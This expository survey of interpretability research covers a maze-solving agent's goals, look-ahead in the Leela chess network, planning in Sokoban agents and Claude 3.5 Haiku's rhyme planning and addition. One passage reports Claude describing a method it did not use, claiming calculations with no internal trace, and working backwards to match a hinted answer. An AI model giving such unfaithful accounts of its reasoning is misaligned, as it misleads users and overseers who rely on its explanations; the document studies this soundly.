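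Three coefficients had the sign the team expected. The mouse was more likely to go for the cheese when the cheese was close to the top-right corner, a short walk from the decision square, or close to the decision square in a straight line, ignoring walls. The team also expected the mouse to choose the cheese more often when the decision square was near the top right, as it usually was in training, but the fourth coefficient linked a greater distance from that corner with choosing the cheese. Turner and his co-authors wrote that this confused them and that they suspected their statistical model was too simple.

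A reader, Dan Braun, pointed out that when features are strongly correlated, even the sign of a coefficient can mislead. Suppose an outcome depends only on A, and B is always nearly equal to A. The formula 3A − 2B then predicts the outcome almost as well as A alone, but B has no effect on the outcome despite its negative coefficient.

In April 2023, Peli Grietzer and Alex Turner followed up this warning in *Behavioural statistics for a maze-solving agent*, using 5,239 mazes that had a decision square. On its own, the decision square's distance from the top right predicted the outcome slightly worse than always guessing "cheese". It improved predictions only in combination with other features, and its coefficient then reversed sign. Grietzer and Turner concluded that this fourth coefficient was an artifact. The other three features predicted the outcome with 82.4 per cent accuracy, compared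 with 71.4 per cent for always guessing "cheese".

One commenter had given a probability of only 32 to 40 per cent, depending on the measure of distance, that a decision square near the corner would make the mouse more likely to choose the cheese. For about six weeks, the regression seemed to support this forecast over the team's expectation, but after the correction it was no longer evidence for either.

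The follow-up also weakened a result that the team had predicted. Before the project began, Turner proposed testing whether straight-line distance to the cheese matters after accounting for walking distance. If the agent simply values later rewards less, its behavior should depend only on the number of steps, but the team expected from shard theory that straight-line distance would matter too. The March post presented this effect as a main finding. But when Grietzer and Turner repeated the analysis on another 10,000 runs, leaving out straight-line distance did not reduce accuracy. They described the evidence as weak, and Turner said that in hindsight he would not have made the effect a headline result.

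Mini and colleagues later ran the regression on 13 networks that differed in the size of the region where the cheese appeared during training. The coefficients for the other two features were negative in all 13, as expected. The coefficient for straight-line distance from the decision square was negative in nine, zero in three and positive in one. The effect of straight-line distance, which Turner singled out beforehand, is therefore the least secure of the three and only weakly confirms the prediction.

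The public forecasts about behaviour had mixed success. One commenter gave a 90 per cent probability that the mouse would be more likely to take cheese closer to the top-right square, and that distance turned out to be the strongest influence. Two others expected the mouse to go for the cheese within some threshold distance and otherwise head for the corner, and one suggested a cut-off of about five squares. But Grietzer and Turner found that the effect of distance was fairly smooth.

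### One goal, several goals or something weirder

The team made another mistake that it noticed only late in the project. Despite having recorded its predictions, it fitted what it saw to the answer it expected. It had expected at least two goals, reaching the cheese and reaching the top-right corner, and it "wrote off deviations" as exceptions when the mouse did something else. In some mazes, the mouse goes to neither place. Turner and colleagues corrected the mistake in the March post, writing that the network's goals are richer than a combination of those two.

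Mini and colleagues concluded that the network pursues several goals that depend on context. If so, the commenter who gave an 80 per cent probability to a single goal was the most clearly wrong. It is harder to say whether the people who favoured several goals or those who favoured "something weirder" were right, because Turner didn't define the boundary between the two. The team that proposed the theory also wrote the questions and interpreted the results. Some questions asked what the team would conclude, and one commenter answered two of these with "conclude what you want%".

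The evidence doesn't completely rule out a single goal either. Grietzer and Turner described one that might fit, in which the agent gains some value at every step for being near the corner and a fixed amount for being on the cheese, cares less about later rewards, and doesn't know that reaching the cheese ends the game. They doubted that this would predict behaviour well in detail, but said it deserved a fair test.

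Turner had promised a later post with the team's own answers, and the March results repeated the promise, but the post doesn't seem to have appeared. None of the posts listed under the questionnaire as linking to it reviews the predictions. Turner also told a reader that the team had no answers to some of the questions, which he had included partly to avoid revealing what the team had found. The public can therefore check the forecasts of a handful of commenters but only a few of the team's, and nobody has scored the full set.

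### Whether a small network says anything about stronger agents

In the discussion under the April post, a critic argued that the network was too weak to support conclusions about more capable agents. The critic said a larger network with a different architecture might learn an explicit path-finding algorithm, which would let it reach the cheese much more often. The critic also predicted that as agents improve, describing them as choosing actions whose consequences serve a goal will become simpler and more accurate than describing them as collections of shards.

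A member of the team replied that the network was not weak at its task. It reached the cheese in nearly every training maze, and so did a version with a quarter as many channels in each layer. Networks trained with cheese in larger regions behaved similarly, and even one trained with cheese anywhere in a 15-by-15 region sometimes went to the top-right corner instead of to the cheese. The team member also doubted that anyone would have called the network too weak before seeing the results.

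This answers the claim that the network was too small, but another participant thought the real problem was that the training task was too simple. The critic likewise suspected that slightly more varied training would produce a mouse that nearly always finds the cheese. The critic offered a bet on DreamerV3, a reinforcement learning method that also learns a model of its environment, giving even odds that an agent trained this way would find the cheese in more than 90 per cent of test mazes. The team member said that result would be somewhat surprising, and more than 99 per cent would be very surprising.

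In the reply, the team member also conceded that search is awkward in a deep convolutional network, and considered it basically ruled out unless the architecture changed quite a bit. This helps the critic, because if this network could hardly have learned to search for a route, its lack of a single goal that it plans towards is weak evidence about networks that could learn to search.

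## Look-ahead in chess and other game-playing networks

Chess is a stronger test of whether networks compute anything about the future than the Othello and maze cases. Othello-GPT can judge legal moves with many local rules, and the maze-solving network could hardly have learned to search for a route. Human chess players and conventional chess programs work out what could follow a move before choosing it, but some neural networks play very well while computing each move in a single pass. In 2024, Jenner and colleagues asked whether such a network relies only on heuristics or also uses look-ahead. Heuristics are shallow rules that map features of the current position to a move, while look-ahead is internal computation about future steps that affects the current output.

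### Why heuristics might have been enough

A chess player can use a heuristic to find a strong move without working through its consequences. For example, a knight move that attacks two pieces at once often wins one of them, and a network could learn to favour such moves from the arrangement of the pieces alone. A large enough collection of these heuristics might produce strong play.

Jenner and colleagues cite two findings that support this idea. In 2016, Andreas Veit and colleagues found that residual networks, a family that includes transformers, tend to combine the results of many shallow circuits. Other researchers used a method called the logit lens to convert language models' intermediate activations into predictions, and found that the predictions improve a little at each layer. Both findings fit better with a network that adds up many rules than with one that works through a sequence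 of moves, but neither excludes look-ahead.

The paper presents the question as open, but Erik Jenner expected the network to use look-ahead. In a post published with the results, he recalls feeling "pretty convinced" that any network this strong had to do something like search. The uncertainty was about whether the team could find clear signs of it.

### A knight sacrifice in Leela

The chess engine Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, normally combines a neural network with a program that searches through possible continuations. Jenner and colleagues studied the policy network without the search program. This network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters that gives each legal move a probability. A slightly smaller version, playing without search, has a rating above 2,600 on the chess site Lichess, which is below the best human players but far above most amateurs. The network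 processes each of the 64 squares as a language model processes a token, so researchers can examine the activations for a particular square.

In one puzzle used to test for look-ahead, White moves a knight to g6, and Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn. White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. The rook's move is the third, counting each player's turn as one move. White should give up the knight only because of that third move, so a network that uses look-ahead should have information about h4 that affects its choice of the first move.

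Jenner and colleagues tested this with activation patching, which needs a second position to copy activations from. They generated small random changes to the board, such as adding a pawn or moving a piece, and chose one that switched Leela's choice away from the winning move but hardly affected a much weaker chess network. This focused the test on information that Leela uses and the weaker network doesn't.

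In the example, the inputs differed only on h6, so patching that square had the largest effect in the early layers. Patching g6 had the largest effect in the late layers, because Leela computes a move's score from the activations at its starting and target squares. The researchers expected both results from the architecture, but they were surprised that h4 became important in the middle layers.

The same pattern appeared on average across all the puzzles. The researchers measured each effect as a drop in the log odds of the correct move, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is its probability. Patching the third move's target square in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. For comparison, they took the largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares left after excluding the changed square and the target squares of the first and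 third moves. These effects averaged 0.55, enough to reduce 50 per cent to 37 per cent. This comparison is demanding because it picks the strongest square after the fact.

An attention head called L12H12 often moves this information from the third move's target square to the first move's (from h4 to g6 in the example). The head has 4,096 attention weights, one for each ordered pair of squares, and the weight for this connection was the largest in 29.8 per cent of puzzles. Setting that weight to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of puzzles, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 18 per cent. Setting the other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect.

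Other heads attend to the squares that a knight, bishop or rook could reach. The researchers blocked information from leaving the third move's target square through the heads that matched the piece making that move. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of the puzzles that continued beyond the third move. Doing the same in heads for other pieces had little effect. The network therefore seems to compute what a piece could do from a square it hasn't yet reached.

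Finally, Jenner and colleagues trained a probe to predict the third move's target square from the network's activations and the first move's target square. It was right 92 per cent of the time after layer 12, compared with 15 per cent for a probe on a network with random weights. Together with the patching and ablation results, this is strong evidence of look-ahead.

### What the selection of puzzles allows

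These figures come from about 22,500 puzzles out of 900,000. Jenner and colleagues discarded a puzzle if the weaker network gave any of the winning side's moves a probability above 10 per cent, or if Leela gave any of them less than 50 per cent. They also required the opponent's reply to be fairly obvious, since otherwise no probe could predict the third move.

The filters use only the networks' outputs, so they don't select directly for activity on the third move's target square. The researchers also did not tune the thresholds on their interpretability results. However, Jenner writes that early experiments on a broader set of puzzles gave noisy results and often small effects, and that removing the puzzles the weaker network could solve immediately made the results cleaner. The selection is fair for showing that Leela uses look-ahead somewhere, but the average effects apply only to puzzles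 like these.

The filtered set also contains unusually many sacrifices. In 83 per cent of its puzzles, compared with 47 per cent of the original puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture the piece that just moved there. Most effects were much weaker in the remaining 17 per cent. For L12H12 the pattern reversed, and removing the single connection mattered less than removing all the others.

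In the podcast episode *38.3* (Filan, 2024), Jenner said that some of the filtered puzzles showed no effect. He guessed that look-ahead always runs to some extent, but that heuristics often determine the answer without it. The mechanisms also seemed much less common in random positions, where Leela's good decisions account for much of its strength. The study therefore shows that Leela uses look-ahead in some difficult positions, but not how much of its ordinary play depends on it.

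A reader of Jenner's post objected that the network might only recognise patterns that span several moves. It could learn that the knight sacrifice works when the king is on h8 and a rook can reach the h-file, then learn exceptions one by one, such as a bishop that can drop back to h6 and block the check. Such a network's output would also depend on whether h4 is available, so patching h4 would disrupt it too. The reader reserved the term "look-ahead" for a general procedure that would handle an exception absent from its training.

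Jenner replied that there are many cases between recognising one pattern and running a fully general algorithm, and placed Leela somewhere in the middle because the same attention heads seem to be used in a broad range of positions. The objection shows that the experiments by Jenner and colleagues can't establish how well the mechanism would work on unfamiliar combinations. It doesn't refute look-ahead in the weaker sense they use, in which the network represents future moves and these affect its choice.

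### Longer sequences and alternative moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the experiments to the fifth and seventh moves. The count starts with the move Leela is about to choose and includes the opponent's replies, so the seventh move is the player's fourth. Patching the fifth move's target square affected the choice of first move in most groups of five-move puzzles. Probes could read the seventh move's target square only weakly, though better than from a random network. Cruz considers looking this far ahead close to Leela's limit.

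Cruz also sorted the puzzles by which moves share a target square, and found that Leela handles the groups differently. Among three-move puzzles, head L12H12 mattered most when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved and the player then moved to a different square, as in the knight sacrifice. It also mattered more when the sequence ended in checkmate. Another head, L12H17, was more active in longer sequences without checkmate. This specialisation partly supports the pattern-recognition view. But L12H12 seemed to respond to the same capture pattern whether it came at the start of a sequence or two moves later, which suggests a reusable mechanism.

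Jenner and colleagues avoided the word "search" because they studied only one line of play at a time, whereas search involves comparing several. Cruz tested 609 puzzles with two good first moves, each with a probability of about 50 per cent. Disrupting the third move of one line often made Leela more likely to choose the first move of the other, so both lines seem to influence the decision. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) split a newer Leela network into more readable features and found that it processes candidate moves largely in parallel. Leela therefore probably weighs several continuations, but Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

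### Planning in Sokoban

Researchers found a clearer mechanism in networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

Reinforcement learning researchers traditionally associated planning with model-based agents, which use an explicit model of their environment to try out actions in advance. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) explored the hypothesis that planning could also arise in model-free agents, which have no such model. Their model-free agent solved 99 per cent of test levels with four boxes, and solved more levels when it had extra time before its first move. They called this success "perhaps surprising". But they judged planning only by the agent's behaviour, which complex heuristics might also have produced.

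Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes on the internal activations of an agent of this type. The probes predicted, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next enter it and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Together, the predictions formed routes that usually led from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps, the predictions became more accurate, as one would expect if the agent was still working on its plan.

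They then built levels with a short route and a long one, and steered the agent towards the long route by adding the probes' directions to its activations. At the last layer, this worked in 98.8 per cent of levels for the agent's own route and 80.6 per cent for a box's route. Adding random directions worked in 27.8 and 4.1 per cent of levels, respectively. The internal routes therefore guide the agent's behaviour over many steps.

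*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports that a probe could predict box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90 per cent accuracy. The agent sometimes walked in circles before making an irreversible push. Its plan changed 60 per cent faster during these circles than at other times, so the circling seems to give it extra time to compute. However, the researchers concluded with low confidence that the agent did not search, because they found no sign that it held several plans at once or compared their values.

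*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by some of the same researchers, traced the planning mechanism in the network's weights. Some of the network's channels each stand for one direction, and a high activation on a square means that a box there will move in that direction. The weights extend each box's route one square at a time, forwards from the box and backwards from the target. If a route runs into a wall, negative activations spread back along it and erase its last steps, which lets another route take over.

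When two routes compete for the same box, the one with the stronger activations suppresses the other. When the researchers removed the connections responsible in a level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active. They also blocked the storage of information between steps in the 59 channels that carry routes, which lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5 per cent.

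This partly reverses the 2024 finding, since the network does hold competing plans and choose between them. But the network doesn't fully meet the earlier paper's definition of search, which requires choosing the plan with the highest predicted value. Its activations don't encode route length, and it tends to choose short routes only because they connect to the target sooner. Taufeeque and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the agent is a mesa-optimiser, a trained network that pursues goals through internal reasoning. Their conclusion depends on counting a route's strength as a kind of value.

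The weights also encode where each push would take a box, which is part of a model of the game. The agent may therefore have learned such a model even though its training was "model-free". Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a ResNet, a deep convolutional network that lacks the Sokoban agent's repeated computation. This casts some doubt on the maze team member's view that such an architecture basically rules out search, although a plan need not come from search.

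### Who expected heuristics alone

The claim that game-playing networks use only heuristics is false for Leela in some positions and for these Sokoban agents. It is harder to find anyone who recorded that claim before the results, and Jenner expected the opposite. The reader who raised the pattern-recognition objection had the impression that transformers don't learn search in chess, but wrote this after seeing the results. For Leela, the claim therefore counts as at most a weakly documented failed assumption.

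The record of researchers' expectations is better for model-free agents. Guez and colleagues note that many definitions of planning require an explicit model. Those definitions show how the field thought about planning, but they aren't forecasts. Guez and colleagues also published the hypothesis that a model-free agent could learn to plan, six years before Bush and colleagues found plans inside one. This comes close to a confirmed prediction, but Guez's group had already seen the agent's behaviour and gave no probability.

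### Solutions that the network drops

Leela doesn't always play the move that its look-ahead supports. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, adapted the logit lens to show which move Leela would choose if it stopped after a given layer. The estimated rating of Leela's play rose from 609 after the first layer to 1,670 after the second-to-last layer and 2,268 for the full network. Later layers improve Leela's play overall but sometimes replace a correct move with a wrong one.

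Using nearly the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 "forgotten" puzzles, in which an intermediate layer has the solution but the final output doesn't. In another 23,601 puzzles that met the filters, the final output was correct. Once the earlier winning moves in a forgotten puzzle have been played, Leela gives each later one a probability above 50 per cent.

Look-ahead might have failed in these positions, so Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier tests on them. Patching the third move's target square again had an unusually large effect. Removing the single L12H12 connection lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of forgotten puzzles, much as it had in solved ones. Probes found the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent in solved puzzles. Look-ahead was still operating, but the correct move's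 first place did not always depend on it. In forgotten puzzles that showed signs of look-ahead and still had the correct move first at the second-to-last layer, removing the connection displaced that move only 29.9 per cent of the time.

The correct line involved a sacrifice in 87.3 per cent of forgotten puzzles, and Leela usually chose a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues found that late layers increasingly favour moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats. When they steered the network to put less weight on the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change raised the share solved from 88.6 to 92.4 per cent, with 519 puzzles newly solved and 129 newly failed.

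This is good evidence that a preference for safe play contributes to the errors, but it doesn't fully isolate the cause. With the same steering, Leela also solved 34.4 per cent of the general puzzles it had not solved at any layer, so the steering did more than restore solutions found in earlier layers and then lost. Puzzles reward bold moves unusually often, so more aggressive play should in itself improve a network's results on them.

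Leela probably learned a preference for safe moves that works in ordinary games and applied it to these rare positions, where it doesn't. Training on these positions would have favoured the correct move. The policy network learns to match how often the full engine's search visits each move, and when Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, the correct move was the most visited in 99.4 per cent of them.

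Lin and colleagues used a different method and found a similar error in the newer Leela network. In one position, the network gave an immediate checkmate a probability of 28.8 per cent and a more cautious move 35.8 per cent. They traced this to the network giving too much weight to a defensive concern involving a pawn on g2. This is only one case, but it suggests that the problem isn't limited to the network that Sandmann and colleagues steered.

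These results contradict the assumption that finding an algorithm inside a network is enough to predict how the network will behave. Researchers plausibly held this assumption, since Sandmann and colleagues describe growing confidence in the field that identifying circuits explains behaviour, but that description is the main evidence that they did. Jenner and colleagues did not assume this, as they claimed only that look-ahead was crucial in certain positions.

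The inference worked better for addition modulo 113, where training removed the memorised answers and left one algorithm to determine the output. Competing preferences are more useful in Leela. When Sandmann and colleagues restored the search program, taking move probabilities from the second-to-last layer helped the engine solve forgotten puzzles with less search, but made it worse on puzzles the full network already solved.

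## Planning rhymes and adding numbers in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Looking ahead helps a chess network win games, but a language model learns mostly by predicting the next token, so it is less clear why it would prepare for a word several tokens away. In March 2025, Anthropic's researchers published a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's lightweight production model, that covered rhyming couplets and two-digit sums, among other tasks. They found that the model prepares for later words when it writes couplets, and that it adds numbers by a different method from the one it describes when asked.

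### Two ways to write a rhyming line

The main example started from the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Its last word had to rhyme with "grab it" and make sense after a line about a carrot.

Anthropic expected the model to improvise such a line, writing most of it without having chosen an ending and looking for a suitable rhyme only at the last word. Two parallel paths would meet at that word, one ensuring that it made sense and the other that it rhymed. This is the natural guess for a next-word predictor, but improvising may leave no rhyme that fits the sentence. For example, "His hunger was a powerful" can end in "habit" but hardly in "rabbit". The alternative is to choose the ending first and write towards it.

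### Attribution graphs

The researchers compared these possibilities using attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how internal features influence one another and the output on a single prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method. The researchers first train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the output of the model's MLP layers from their input. Its features are rarely active, like those of an SAE. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features. Putting it in place of the MLP layers gives a "replacement model", and the graph describes that model.

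Each arrow in the graph represents one feature's activation multiplied by the weight connecting it to another feature. Suppose a "rabbit" feature activates when its total input exceeds 1. A rhyme feature with an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.4 contributes 0.8, and a carrot feature with an activation of 1 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 0.5. The total is 1.3, so the "rabbit" feature is active, and the graph shows that both inputs were necessary.

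The replacement model is an imperfect copy. In tests on a small 18-layer model, the replacement with the largest transcoder predicted the same next token as the original only half the time, although the test left out the easiest tokens. For each graph, the researchers therefore add correction terms that make the output match exactly, and they copy the attention patterns from the original model. Nobody can interpret the correction terms, and the graph doesn't show why an attention head attended to particular tokens. The replacement model could also produce the same output through different computations from the original's.

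For these reasons, Lindsey and colleagues treat a graph as a hypothesis and test it by changing activations in Claude itself. They estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They describe their published cases as a biased sample of successes, so the cases can show that a mechanism exists but not how common it is.

### "Rabbit" at the line break

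Lindsey and colleagues traced the word "rabbit" back through the graph and found important parts of the circuit at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit", which later raised the score of "rabbit" as the final word.

Interventions supported this account. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model ended the line with "habit". Perrigo reports in *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* that suppressing the rhyme feature produced "jaguar". The researchers also injected a feature for "green", taken from another poem, and the model wrote a sensible line ending in "green" that no longer rhymed. Steering towards "green" had an effect only at the line break.

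Lindsey and colleagues also traced the word "like" in the middle of the line, to test whether the stored word affected more than the ending. The "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which lead to phrases such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model changed the wording before the last word to suit "habit". This is the best evidence that the model writes towards its planned ending.

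The researchers then injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70 per cent of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green." One line listed as a success for "rabbit" ends in "hare", so the feature may represent the idea of a rabbit more than the word.

This test shows that the model can usually write towards an ending that researchers supply, but not how often it picks one itself. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. Either the model doesn't always plan, or the transcoder has no feature for some of the words.

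### Planning in other language models

Other researchers can't repeat the study because Claude's weights are not public. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) makes this criticism and adds that the evidence consists of a few persuasive examples. Several groups have since looked for planning in open models, with mixed results.

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the same carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, which answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They counted a feature as planning only if it promoted a later word and suppressing it early changed the next token, changed something in between and removed the later word. No feature passed this test. The features for "habit" mattered only at the last token, where features for sounds combined with features for compulsion, such as "had to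 grab". Anthropic had expected to find a similar circuit in Claude.

The same small model did plan in some programming tasks. While writing code to sort a list by the second item in each entry, it had a feature for "1", the index of that item, several tokens before writing it. Suppressing the feature made the model close the bracket early without writing the "1".

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) distinguish two requirements for planning. In forward planning, an internal representation causes the model to produce a particular later word. In backward planning, it also causes the model to write a context that suits that word. Ameisen, who had worked on the Claude study, and Hanna tested Qwen-3 models on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model must write "an" because "accountant" comes next. The two smallest models always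 chose "a". The largest model they examined internally, which has 14 billion parameters, chose "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that called for it, and switching off its "accountant" features made "an" less likely.

Hanna and Ameisen's results for couplets were weaker. When they changed rhyme features at the end of the first line, the larger models switched to a new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60 per cent. The words leading up to the rhyme also changed, but they suited the new rhyme no better than the original words did. The models therefore planned forward to a rhyme but showed little sign of planning backward from it.

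Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion after steering 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged the difference in activations between first lines with two different rhymes, then added it at the end of a new first line. Without steering, Gemma2 9B followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards words like "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

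To test for backward planning, researchers removed the first line and the final word and asked the model to finish what was left. In every model, the new ending matched the original rhyme more often than chance. The researchers concluded that implicit planning is universal, although weaker in small models.

The steering results alone don't justify that conclusion. In most of the models, steering worked well only at the last word of the first line. A model without a plan would also use that word when producing a rhyme, so changing the word's representation would still change the rhyme. The test with the missing first line is better evidence, but beating chance is a much weaker standard than Hanna and Ameisen's.

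Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested whether models store information about the coming rhyme at the line break and whether they use it. They trained probes to predict the rhyme word from activations there and found some of this information in the larger models of all three families they studied. They then patched in activations from a prompt with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this switched the rhyme in 63 per cent of completions at the best layer. In Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters and Llama-3 models with up to 70 billion, it had almost no effect, and the models kept relying on the rhyme word itself.

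The Gemma figure comes from only five pairs of prompts and ranged from 40 to 90 per cent across them. But Ma and Rui also traced most of the effect to five attention heads that carry information from the rhyme word to the line break. Steering gave the same contrast between the largest models of the three families. Maar and colleagues likewise found that steering at the line break had a strong effect only in Gemma3 27B and Gemma2 9B. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama lacks the mechanism.

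The finding about Claude 3.5 Haiku still stands, but the open models give little reason to assume that other language models write couplets the same way. Planning may also be unusually easy to find in rhyme. *Prolepsis* is a term for early commitment to an outcome, and *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) reports that neither code types nor cooking vocabulary produced the distinct groups of features needed to locate a plan. The models might still plan in those areas in a way this method can't detect.

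Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* describes a tool that produces written explanations of a model's internal activity. Its explanations indicate that Claude Opus 4.6, a newer model than Claude 3.5 Haiku, plans in advance to end the couplet with "rabbit". However, the couplet had been public since March 2025, so Opus 4.6 may have seen it in training.

### What the team expected

Accounts differ somewhat on what Anthropic's researchers believed beforehand. Lindsey and colleagues write that they initially hypothesised that the model improvised its rhymes. Anthropic's post makes the stronger claim that the researchers set out to show that the model did not plan. Perrigo gives a similar account in TIME and adds that the result contradicted conventional wisdom "in at least some quarters".

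But on the day of publication, Joshua Batson, one of the senior researchers, told VentureBeat that beforehand he "would have guessed the model is thinking ahead in various contexts". Chris Olah, who leads the team, wrote in an online comment that many researchers, himself included, had long believed that predicting the next word really well requires much more than that. His example was the answer "An astronomer", where choosing "An" depends on knowing the next word.

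One reader of the LessWrong copy of Anthropic's post found it "shocking" that the team hadn't expected planning, because language models since GPT-2 had written poetry that seemed impossible without anticipating a rhyme at least a handful of tokens ahead. A team member replied that they had not doubted planning in general. They had considered various hypotheses, including "unknown unknowns", and had not clearly favoured planning for this poem until they saw the evidence.

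Good rhymes are weaker evidence of planning than they seem, because Gemma-2-2B rhymed with "grab it" without any detectable plan. The team's guess that Claude 3.5 Haiku improvised its rhymes was therefore reasonable, even for people who thought that models sometimes plan.

Most of the conflict disappears because Batson and Olah were describing what they thought language models do in some contexts, while the paper describes what the team expected in one couplet. The accounts still differ in strength, since setting out to disprove planning suggests more confidence than holding several hypotheses. A researcher who gave improvisation a 60 per cent chance and planning 30 per cent could honestly have made any of these statements. A researcher who gave improvisation 95 per cent for this couplet could have too, but the result would be much stronger evidence against that researcher's prior model.

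Nobody published a probability from before the experiment, so readers can't tell which description is more accurate. The appeal of a surprising result may have shaped the post, while a reader's shock gave the team member a reason to play the guess down. Hindsight also makes this harder to judge, since the team member wrote that interpretability researchers are often surprised by a specific mechanism that later seems obvious. For example, the team had earlier found features for the word "the" in particular contexts and at first thought they indicated a bug.

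The couplet is therefore at most a weakly documented case of a failed assumption about how this model would write this kind of line, not a missed prediction. The broader idea that models prepare for later words was already familiar, because other researchers had been reading upcoming tokens from language models' activations since 2023.

### Adding 36 and 59

Anthropic's post names two obvious ways in which a language model might add 36 and 59 without writing out the steps. It could have memorised the answer, or it could follow the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The attribution graph showed something else, with two paths working in parallel:

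- One path estimates the size of the sum. It combines a feature for numbers near 36 with one for numbers near 60, and activates a feature for sums near 92.
- The other path finds the last digit. It combines features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9, and activates a feature for sums ending in 5.

Of the numbers that end in 5, 95 is the closest to 92, so the two paths together give the right answer. These numbers are 10 apart, so the estimate picks out the correct one as long as it is off by less than 5. No step carries a 1, because the estimate replaces adding the tens column.

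The model has memorised part of this, since it gets the last digit from a kind of lookup table for adding single digits. It also uses the table when no sum is written out. Lindsey and colleagues found the same "6 plus 9" feature active when the model had to predict the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's volume number plus 1959 gives the year, so the answer was 1995. Replacing the feature with one for "9 plus 9" changed the prediction to 1998. This is good evidence that the feature does arithmetic in Claude itself and isn't merely a product of the replacement model.

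When the researchers asked Claude how it had reached 95, it answered that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. They traced how the model had produced 95 in that conversation and found the same features as when it was given the addition problem alone. Claude had described a correct way to add, but the graph showed that it had used a different one.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch between the model's explanation and its method to how it learned each. It learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people wrote, while training shaped its internal method directly, without teaching it to describe that method. Nothing in this process would make the explanation match the method. A LessWrong reader took the result as a sign of poor introspection more than deception, which fits this account.

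The parallel paths are best classed as an unforeseen mechanism rather than an overturned expectation, because Anthropic mentions memorisation and the schoolbook method as possibilities without claiming that the team had expected either. The study also includes other false explanations besides Claude's account of how it adds. When asked for the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes claimed to have done a calculation that the researchers found no trace of. When given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and chose intermediate steps that led to the hint, much as it planned a line of verse to end in "rabbit". The evidence for working backwards is stronger than the evidence that no calculation took place, because the graphs capture only a fraction of what the model computes.

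## Whether single neurons are meaningful

Anthropic's researchers studied how Claude rhymes and adds by tracing the features of a second network rather than Claude's own neurons. Many other researchers also avoided single neurons because they believed that those in a language model mix too many concepts to be interpretable. Opinion on this has changed more than once. Olah and colleagues responded to early doubts by describing interpretable neurons in "Zoom In", but within three years the field had largely turned away from neurons again. In 2026, several groups presented evidence that the field had given up on them too early.

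### Three concepts in two dimensions

"Zoom In" described polysemantic neurons as well as curve detectors. The most famous of these polysemantic neurons responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In another example, a car detector in one layer seemed to spread across several neurons in the next layer that mainly detected dogs. Olah and colleagues thought the network was storing the car feature in those neurons and that later neurons could recover it.

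The superposition hypothesis became the leading explanation for polysemanticity. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* defines superposition as representing more features than the activations have dimensions. With more features than neurons, some neurons must take part in several features. Superposition is therefore one possible cause of the polysemanticity that researchers observe in neurons.

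Suppose a network has two activations and must represent three concepts: dogs, taxes and rain. It can give the concepts directions 120° apart: (1, 0) for dogs, (−0.5, 0.87) for taxes and (−0.5, −0.87) for rain. A later neuron detects a concept by multiplying each activation by the matching number in that concept's direction, adding the results and replacing a negative total with zero.

| Concepts present | Activations | Dog score | Tax score | Rain score |
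|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Dogs and taxes | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

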